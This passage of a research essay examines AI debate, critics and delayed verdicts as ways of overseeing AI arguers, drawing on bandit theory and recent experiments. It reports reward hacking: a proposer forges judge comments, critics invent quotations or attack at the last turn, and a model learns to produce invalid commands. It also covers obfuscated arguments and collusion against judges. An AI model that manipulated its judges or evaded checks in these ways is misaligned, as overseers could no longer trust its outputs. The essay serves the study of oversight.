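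An immediate rating depends on the shopper's expectations, which the chatbot can inflate. The method works because the simulator predicts what will happen without reading the chatbot's advice. The simulator may still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them.

The shop is an easy case because the simulator could use facts about each product. For a mathematical argument, the simulator would have to predict whether someone will find a flaw, and a simulator that could do that reliably would already be the checker that developers lack. Simulation is more promising when the consequences of advice are easier to predict than its reasoning is to check.

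Much of the 2026 research on "hindsight" in training, including *RELACE* and *From Outcomes to Actions*, uses the result of a finished task to work out which of its steps deserve credit. That could help developers make better use of a verdict, but they wouldn't get the verdict any sooner.

### Using questions that already have answers

Developers can avoid waiting by training on questions that have already been settled, because a question that took ten years to settle then takes no longer to score than one that took a day. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones for training, along with news articles from before each prediction date. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also scores forecasts against events that have since happened.

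Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, went further by letting the model search for its own evidence. They used more than 2,100 settled questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and tried to block any information published after each question's cut-off date. Training improved the match between the model's probabilities and the outcomes by 30–40% and reduced searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25.

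The filtering matters because a model that can find or recall the answer can get a high reward without learning to reason about the question. Live forecasting avoids this problem because the answer, such as tomorrow's temperature, doesn't exist yet.

Checked arguments are harder to find in large numbers than checked forecasts. The SCORE project retested 164 social science papers over several years, fewer than the invented example uses in a single update. Developers could instead use mathematics with computer-checkable proofs or programming tasks with thorough tests, where checking takes minutes. They would then have to hope that a model trained to be right about these questions also gives its most accurate answers to questions that take longer to settle. The forecasting studies don't test this, because all their questions can be settled clearly.

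### What learning theory says about delay

Mathematicians have studied how much late feedback slows learning in a simple setting called a bandit problem. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses one of K actions and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. An action might be a style of argument, with a loss of 1 if the argument is flawed. The learner finds out the loss of the chosen action d rounds later and never finds out the losses of the other actions. The learner's *regret* is its expected total loss minus the total loss of the single action that would have been best over all T rounds.

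Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, proved that the lowest regret a learner can guarantee grows roughly as

√((K + d) × T)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The losses may change from round to round in any pattern, as long as the pattern doesn't react to the learner's choices.

A slightly worse result is easy to derive. If d + 1 separate learners take turns, each receives the verdict on its last choice before it chooses again. Each plays T ÷ (d + 1) rounds and has a regret of about √(K × T ÷ (d + 1)), the standard result without delay, for a total of about √((d + 1) × K × T). Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues improved on this with a single learner that updates whenever a verdict arrives, so that K and d are added in the formula instead of multiplied.

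With 10 actions and a million rounds, the formula gives:

| Delay in rounds | Approximate regret | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 316,000 | 0.32 |

The average regret keeps falling as T grows, so delay slows learning, sometimes severely, but doesn't prevent it. When d is much larger than K, the average regret is about √(d ÷ T), which depends only on how long the learner runs compared with the delay. To bring it down to 0.1, the learner has to run for 100 times the delay, which is about four days if verdicts take an hour and more than eight years if they take 30 days. Producing arguments faster doesn't help, because it increases the number awaiting a verdict in the same proportion.

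This is the worst case, in which the best style of argument may keep changing. Delay does much less harm if each style's average quality stays the same. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, showed that a fixed delay of d rounds then adds a one-off loss of at most about d rounds. A developer would lose roughly the first month and then learn about as fast as with immediate verdicts.

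In *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019) allowed delays to differ between rounds and proved a regret bound of about √((K × T + D) × ln K), where D is the sum of the delays. They also gave a method that skips rounds whose verdicts take too long, though each skipped round can increase the regret by as much as 1.

All these results concern a learner that changes only when a verdict arrives. They therefore support withholding the reward until the verdict, but not giving it immediately based on a judge who may be wrong. The proof for fixed delays also requires the learner to change slowly enough that no action's probability grows by more than a factor of about 2.7 while a verdict is pending. In the invented example, the trick became almost 1,000 times as common before the first verdict.

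### Errors that nobody finds

Some verdicts never arrive. If they go missing at random, learning only takes longer. Lancewicki and colleagues found that when a quarter of the verdicts arrive, regret is about four times as large as when all of them do. But verdicts on flaws don't go missing at random, because the best-hidden flaws are missed most often.

Suppose a model can argue in a plain style or a slick one. Plain arguments are sound 80% of the time and slick ones 60%. Checkers eventually find every flaw in plain arguments but only a fifth of the flaws in slick ones. They confirm half of the sound arguments in each style.

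| | Plain | Slick |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as sound | 40% | 30% |
| Found to be flawed | 20% | 8% |
| No verdict | 40% | 62% |
| Apparent soundness if no verdict counts as sound | 80% | 92% |
| Apparent soundness if developers ignore arguments with no verdict | 67% | 79% |

The slick style looks better either way, although it produces twice as many flawed arguments as the plain style. More data would only reinforce the learner's wrong choice. If it wrote 100,000 slick arguments a day, it would produce 20,000 more flawed ones than with the plain style, and its average regret would never fall.

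Lancewicki and colleagues simulated a similar problem, in which the good results of the best option and the bad results of the others arrived 5,000 rounds late. A standard method that drops options once they look worse than another dropped the best one. Their own method calculates a range for each option's success rate, using the worst and best possible values of the missing verdicts. In the example, plain arguments could be sound 40% to 80% of the time and slick ones 30% to 92%. These ranges overlap, so the learner keeps trying both.

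That avoids a confident mistake, but it doesn't settle the question. The method's guarantee requires that the share of verdicts that never arrive be at most a quarter of the difference between the options. If the difference is 20 percentage points, at least 95% of the verdicts have to arrive. If 40% never arrive, in some cases no method can tell which option is better.

The learner may also be able to influence which questions never get a verdict. Han and colleagues could safely discard unanswered questions because a forecaster can't delay the weather report. But when Composer's developers discarded invalid commands, Composer learned to produce them. If developers ignore undecided arguments, an AI arguer could learn to make claims that nobody can decide. Obfuscated arguments are especially dangerous because even an opponent who knows that the conclusion is false can't find the flaw.

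Thoroughly checking a random sample removes the bias, because an argument's chance of selection doesn't depend on how well it hides its flaws. One proposed deterrent combines rare audits like these with heavy penalties. About 100 audits of each style would usually be enough to tell 80% from 60%. But auditors have to be able to find the flaws, and someone has to notice the slick style before it can be compared with the plain one.

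### What the theorem leaves out about large models

A bandit learner chooses from a fixed list of actions, but a language model can write more arguments than anyone could list. If every possible argument counted as an action, K would be so large that the bound would be too loose to be useful. Models still learn because rewarding one argument also changes the probability of similar ones. This can spread a flaw to subjects where the judge never rewarded it, but it can also spread a correction. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot trained only on shopping advice became more truthful on general questions when the ratings used hindsight, and less truthful when they didn't.

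Regret compares the learner with the best action on the list. If every style on the list is misleading, the learner can have no regret and still mislead people. The theorem also assumes that the learner's choices don't affect later losses. An AI arguer's choices can affect them if its arguments persuade the people who will judge later arguments, or if they enter the literature that checkers consult.

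The theorem's most serious omission is irreversible harm. It limits each loss to 1, so a learner can make up for a bad month with enough good years. If one of the 3 million arguments persuades an operator to shut off a safety system, later improvement doesn't make up for the harm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a guarantee for settings with irreversible mistakes, but its learner can ask a mentor for help. The learner asks less often as it gains experience, so the mentor's workload can grow more slowly than the number of decisions. However, the mentor has to give good advice before the learner acts, which may be impossible when an argument takes 30 days to check.

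## Using AI critics to check AI debaters

Developers who can't wait a month for a verdict can collect objections from an AI *critic* before they set the reward. A critic looks for flaws in an answer and points them out to the judge. Using critics is the best reply to the worry that AI arguers will overwhelm their checkers, because developers can copy a critic as cheaply as an arguer. If they train on 3 million arguments a month, a critic can read all 3 million.

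### When more copies help

Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a debate about a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The AI programmer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes a step that calls a library, saying the library doesn't behave as the programmer says. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

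As with other copied checkers, more runs of a critic help only if each has some chance of finding the flaw. To beat an obfuscated argument, critics may have to read every step. Suppose a critic can write out and check a step for a tenth of a cent, and would recognise the false one on reaching it. For the two-way branching construction that Barnes and Christiano described, the cost would be:

| Levels | Steps | Cost of checking every step |
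|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | $1 |
| 20 | About 1 million | $1,000 |
| 30 | About 1 billion | $1 million |

Copies of an AI critic could beat a ten-level argument by brute force. But the dishonest debater can add ten more levels by inventing only ten more claims, which multiplies the critics' work by a thousand. Adding critics can't keep up with that growth, so researchers have tried changing the rules of the debate.

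### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped the original theory's assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits both the honest debater's work and the judge's.

One example is a model that drafts a long contract, in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. Paying experts to read the whole contract for every training example would be far too expensive. Instead, one debater breaks its reasoning into steps that a person could judge and predicts the person's judgment of each. The other debater challenges the prediction for one step, and the judge then asks a person about that step alone.

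If the full argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T × log T, while the number of questions people must answer stays constant. An argument with a million steps takes about 20 million units of computation, ignoring constant factors, and a handful of human judgements. The honest debater wins more often than not, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and developers can make the verdict more reliable by repeating the debate and taking the majority result.

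Copied critics are well suited to this kind of debate because every step of the argument is written out, so a thousand copies can check a thousand steps each. But the debating model has to write an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. In the software example, the programmer would have to supply documentation that answered every plausible objection in advance. A model may use a shortcut to establish that an answer is right, when the argument a person could follow is too long for even the model to write.

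### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In *prover-estimator debate*, the prover breaks a claim into parts, and the estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then challenges one part's probability as too high or too low, and that part becomes the next claim to break up. This continues until a person can judge the remaining claim directly. No one has to write out the whole argument or find the false step.

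The prover first gets a small reward that depends on how likely the estimator thinks its answer is. In each later round, the prover gains if the estimator's probabilities for the parts conflict with its earlier probability for the whole, in the direction the prover predicted. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the probabilities for the parts. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The possible reward grows by a fixed factor, ρ, each round, so that catching a lie late makes up for earlier losses.

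To see how this works, take the true claim that a footbridge can hold 100 people. The prover offers an engineer's calculation, a load test and a set of sensor readings, and the claim stands if at least two of the three are sound. In fact all three are. With ρ = 1.5 and one round of breaking up the claim, the largest possible rewards are 0.44 at the start, 0.67 for a conflict and 1 for the human check. The estimator can be honest or try to sink the claim by giving it only a 20% chance:

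| Estimator's strategy | Initial reward | Conflict | Human check | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the claim and every part | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 20% for the claim, 100% for each part | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 20% for the claim, 47% for each part | 0.09 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

If the estimator lies about the claim and then tells the truth about its parts, it contradicts itself. The prover has said that 20% is too low, so it gains 0.67 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.53. To avoid a contradiction, the estimator has to give the parts low probabilities too, at most 47% each if it treats all three alike. The prover then picks one of them, a person finds it sound, and the prover gains 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. In both cases, the estimator loses 0.62 by lying, instead of 0.44.

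Now suppose the prover is lying. It defends a false claim with four parts that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one part is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator gives the claim a 0% chance of being true and each part a 75% chance. If the prover picks a part and says 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four, for an average gain of zero. Its average gain is also zero if it says 75% is too high.

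The estimator has beaten an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw, because the prover can't show that the estimator's doubts are unreasonable. Similarly, an editor can reject a paper without finding an error in it if its authors haven't made their case.

### The stability condition

An honest prover can lose in the same way if its argument is too fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. The bridge argument is stable with ρ = 1.5, because at least two of its three parts must be wrong to change the conclusion. If the claim needed all three parts, one wrong part would be enough and ρ would be 3.

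If the developers had set the rewards for 1.5 anyway, an estimator could give the sound claim 20% and each part 73% without contradicting itself. It would lose 0.36, compared with 0.44 for honest estimates, so it would learn to cast doubt on good arguments.

The 2025 version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem because it defined stability with probabilities that depended on the other parts. Three new co-authors found the error and fixed it in July 2026 by using each part's overall probability, as above.

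For arguments that meet the condition, an honest prover that knows the answer to every part earns an average of at least

1 ÷ ρ^(d+1)

where d is the number of rounds in which it breaks up a claim. No estimator can push its reward below that. If a prover answers only 70% of questions correctly, a good enough estimator can hold it to roughly 70% of that reward. Honesty therefore pays best on average, though the judge may still get individual questions wrong.

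Only the honest prover's guarantee requires stability. If developers use the method on fragile arguments, it will tend to reject true claims rather than accept false ones. That is safer, but a method that rejects most true claims isn't very useful.

The estimator's work also grows steeply with the number of parts. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is 512 for three parts and over a billion for ten. The researchers also have no practical method for building the estimator. Their proof constructs one by repeatedly comparing its guesses with the truth, which nobody has. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but developers have to hope that training produces one.

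Deep arguments also require many debates. Developers need about ρ^d debates, where d is the number of rounds, before they get a useful training signal. With ten rounds, that is about 58 debates if ρ is 1.5 but 1,024 if ρ is 2. An argument that splits every claim into two necessary parts has a ρ of 2, and after ten rounds it has 1,024 steps. For such an argument, the method is no better than following random paths in search of the flaw.

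### Whether honest arguments are stable

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the method on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site. Beth Barnes, who had worked on the original problem, admired the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also thought the paper's title was a bit misleading in its claim to avoid obfuscation.

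Her main objection was that stability rules out arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition allows some accumulation but requires a larger ρ. Jacob Pfau, another participant, asked whether the new result should reassure people, since obfuscation now threatened only the honest side's ability to win. Barnes answered that this had always been the problem. Anyone can avoid accepting false arguments by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated, but the hard part is still accepting the honest ones.

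Irving agreed with much of this. He and Brown-Cohen had proved that stable arguments exist when a claim has enough independent evidence to settle it by a kind of majority vote, as in the bridge example. They left open how often such evidence exists in practice, and whether a judge can tell that three pieces of evidence are independent. If the engineer used the sensor readings in her calculation, the claim about the bridge has less support than it seems to.

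Barnes allowed that the honest debaters in her experiments might have lost because of poor tactics and could have relied more on separate lines of evidence. But she thought it was easy to find cases where this would not work. For example, a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing translations may be right about a sentence because of patterns across millions of others, but have no short argument for its translation. She hoped instead for a way to tell whether the debaters would know which branch of an argument contained a flaw if there were one.

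Existing experiments can't settle this. Irving said that later studies had lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscation, so researchers had put too little work into the details. He wanted more experiments with people and sets of questions designed to provoke the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and she wanted success to mean that they reach the right answer very reliably, which is more demanding than beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin. She is right about the standard, because a method that raises accuracy from 60% to 65% can pass a significance test even if a rare trick defeats it every time.

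Two other commenters pointed out assumptions that could fail. One asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two models are similar, and that letting the estimator see the prover's thoughts or context should stop the prover from hiding things. A much stronger prover could still win. The other asked about human judges with a consistent bias, such as rating every pleasant claim as probable. Irving called this a big issue. He was especially worried about AI systems that do safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

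### What happened in training

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that training models to win debates makes judges more accurate. The researchers assigned the answers that the models argued for, but developers mostly want a model that chooses the right answer itself.

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on competition-style mathematics. A proposer solved a problem, and a critic argued that the solution was wrong. Both were the same model with different instructions. A weaker model judged each debate eight times, and the proposer's reward was the share of votes it won. The critic got the rest. The researchers used the correct answers to measure accuracy but not to train the debaters. For comparison, they trained one model with the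 judge alone and another with the correct answers:

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap, but it made a bigger difference later in training. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell as the proposer learned to manipulate the judge by writing fake comments from the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's own explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability matters more to developers without an answer key than the extra two percentage points, because they can't see when accuracy starts to fall.

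The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. Before the researchers limited how much it could write, it won almost every debate by writing more and more. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same work, reports that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though the critic still used bold type and capitals to demand a verdict in its favour. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Giving the proposer a rebuttal largely made up for the weaker judge.

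Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a one-sided critic. Developers keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so the critic can behave like a "highly motivated defense attorney" as long as the pressure makes that answer better. This is reasonable, but a critic limited to 150 words may not have room to explain a subtle mistake. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train critics. One critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but another that had to convince the judge of the truth improved only slowly. Finding a flaw is a different skill from getting a judge to accept it, and copying a critic that lacks the second skill doesn't help.

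Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on easier problems. The proposer became more accurate there too, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false criticisms. A weak judge came to reject many correct solutions. In debates where the critic spoke last, it learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it at the end, when the proposer could no longer reply.

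The proposer improved even though its judge got worse, which can happen if the judge still favors right answers. Suppose the judge used to accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and now accepts 30% and 5%. It rejects many more right answers than before, but a right answer is still the proposer's best chance of winning. A judge that rejects too many right answers can do less damage to training than one that accepts too many wrong ones.

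Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary tests at DeepMind, using a critic that didn't learn worked no better than using none. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found the opposite using a substitute for training that takes less computation. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each criticism, then calculated what would happen if each side picked its best of several attempts. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but choosing better criticisms made no measurable difference. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and visual puzzles but did harm with formal proofs.

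The main experiment had only 28 questions, and the researchers say it couldn't detect a small benefit. Picking the best of ten or twenty attempts also puts far less pressure on a critic than a long training run. A fixed critic may be good enough until the proposer learns to beat it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat advice from a single model only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

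Early results for prover-estimator debate are much worse. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models to use it on questions about long passages. They updated the estimator more often than the prover, as recommended in the theoretical work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate, the prover broke a claim into parts that had little to do with it, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% every time.

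Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and say the failure isn't only due to scale. Their evidence for that is thin, because their largest model had only 8 billion parameters and they could run only 120 rounds of training with it. They don't consider the result a refutation of the theory, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments.

The DeepMind experiment also did not test whether a critic can find a flaw hidden in a long argument, because its critic had one short turn to attack a solution that was already written out. The evidence for copied critics comes from cases where the critic had a fair chance of finding the mistake.

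### Which human remedies work in a debate

Random checks also work well for arguments that can survive a few mistakes. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally able debaters, one of them truthful, so they designed checks that need only one AI system. When a conclusion would still hold even if 1% of the human judgements behind it were wrong, a person has to answer on the order of 100 questions, however many judgements the argument uses. Developers could make an argument this robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

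Random checking still fails when the conclusion depends on every judgement being right. Prover-estimator debate has trouble in the same case. Chen and colleagues' method also requires a precise description of how the judgements combine, and arguments in ordinary prose rarely include one.

Penalties for prolonging an argument work better in a debate than at a journal. Barnes and Christiano introduced them in 2020 because a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, so that the debate never reached a point the judge could settle. Under their rule, a debater has to give up a little of its score to choose where the debate goes next. If neither debater is willing, the debate ends. If only one is willing, it chooses, and if both are, the organisers pick one of them at random. Unlike a submission fee, this doesn't exclude anyone for being poor, because the debaters give up points,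 which are their only objective.

The penalty for each choice prevents stalling, but it can't expose an obfuscated argument. Suppose a debater gains 1 point for winning and loses 0.02 points for each choice. Following ten branches would take away 0.2 points, and following them at random to one of 1,024 steps would have about a 0.1% chance of reaching the flaw. An honest debater who can only guess will stop searching, and the judge will have to decide without seeing the flaw.

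Independent critics are hard to arrange. A copy of the arguer has the same knowledge, as the theory of prover-estimator debate requires, but it probably also has the same blind spots. A different company's model may catch other mistakes, but it may not have the information the arguer is hiding. The discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?* raises a related worry that a critic from the judge's own model family may miss the same errors as the judge. Developers could use both a copy of the arguer and another company's model as critics, and test both on planted flaws, since models from different companies may still make the same mistakes.

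Critics that are meant to be independent can also cooperate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win, and that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They therefore want to start debate training before models are inclined to collude.

A debate also allows checks that no journal could carry out. To expose contradictions, a debater can question a copy of its opponent that was saved earlier in the debate and doesn't know where the argument went next. The judge can demand a machine-checked proof for the mathematical parts of an argument.

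Replication has no equivalent in AI debate, because it needs new evidence. A critic can predict that an experiment will fail when repeated, but the judge has to set the reward before anyone can find out. Evidence from a reader who notices a mistake three years later, or from a patient whose treatment doesn't work, also arrives too late to affect the reward. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on continued training to correct a model's remaining faults, and claims this is good enough only in low-stakes settings, where developers can tolerate some mistakes in the meantime.
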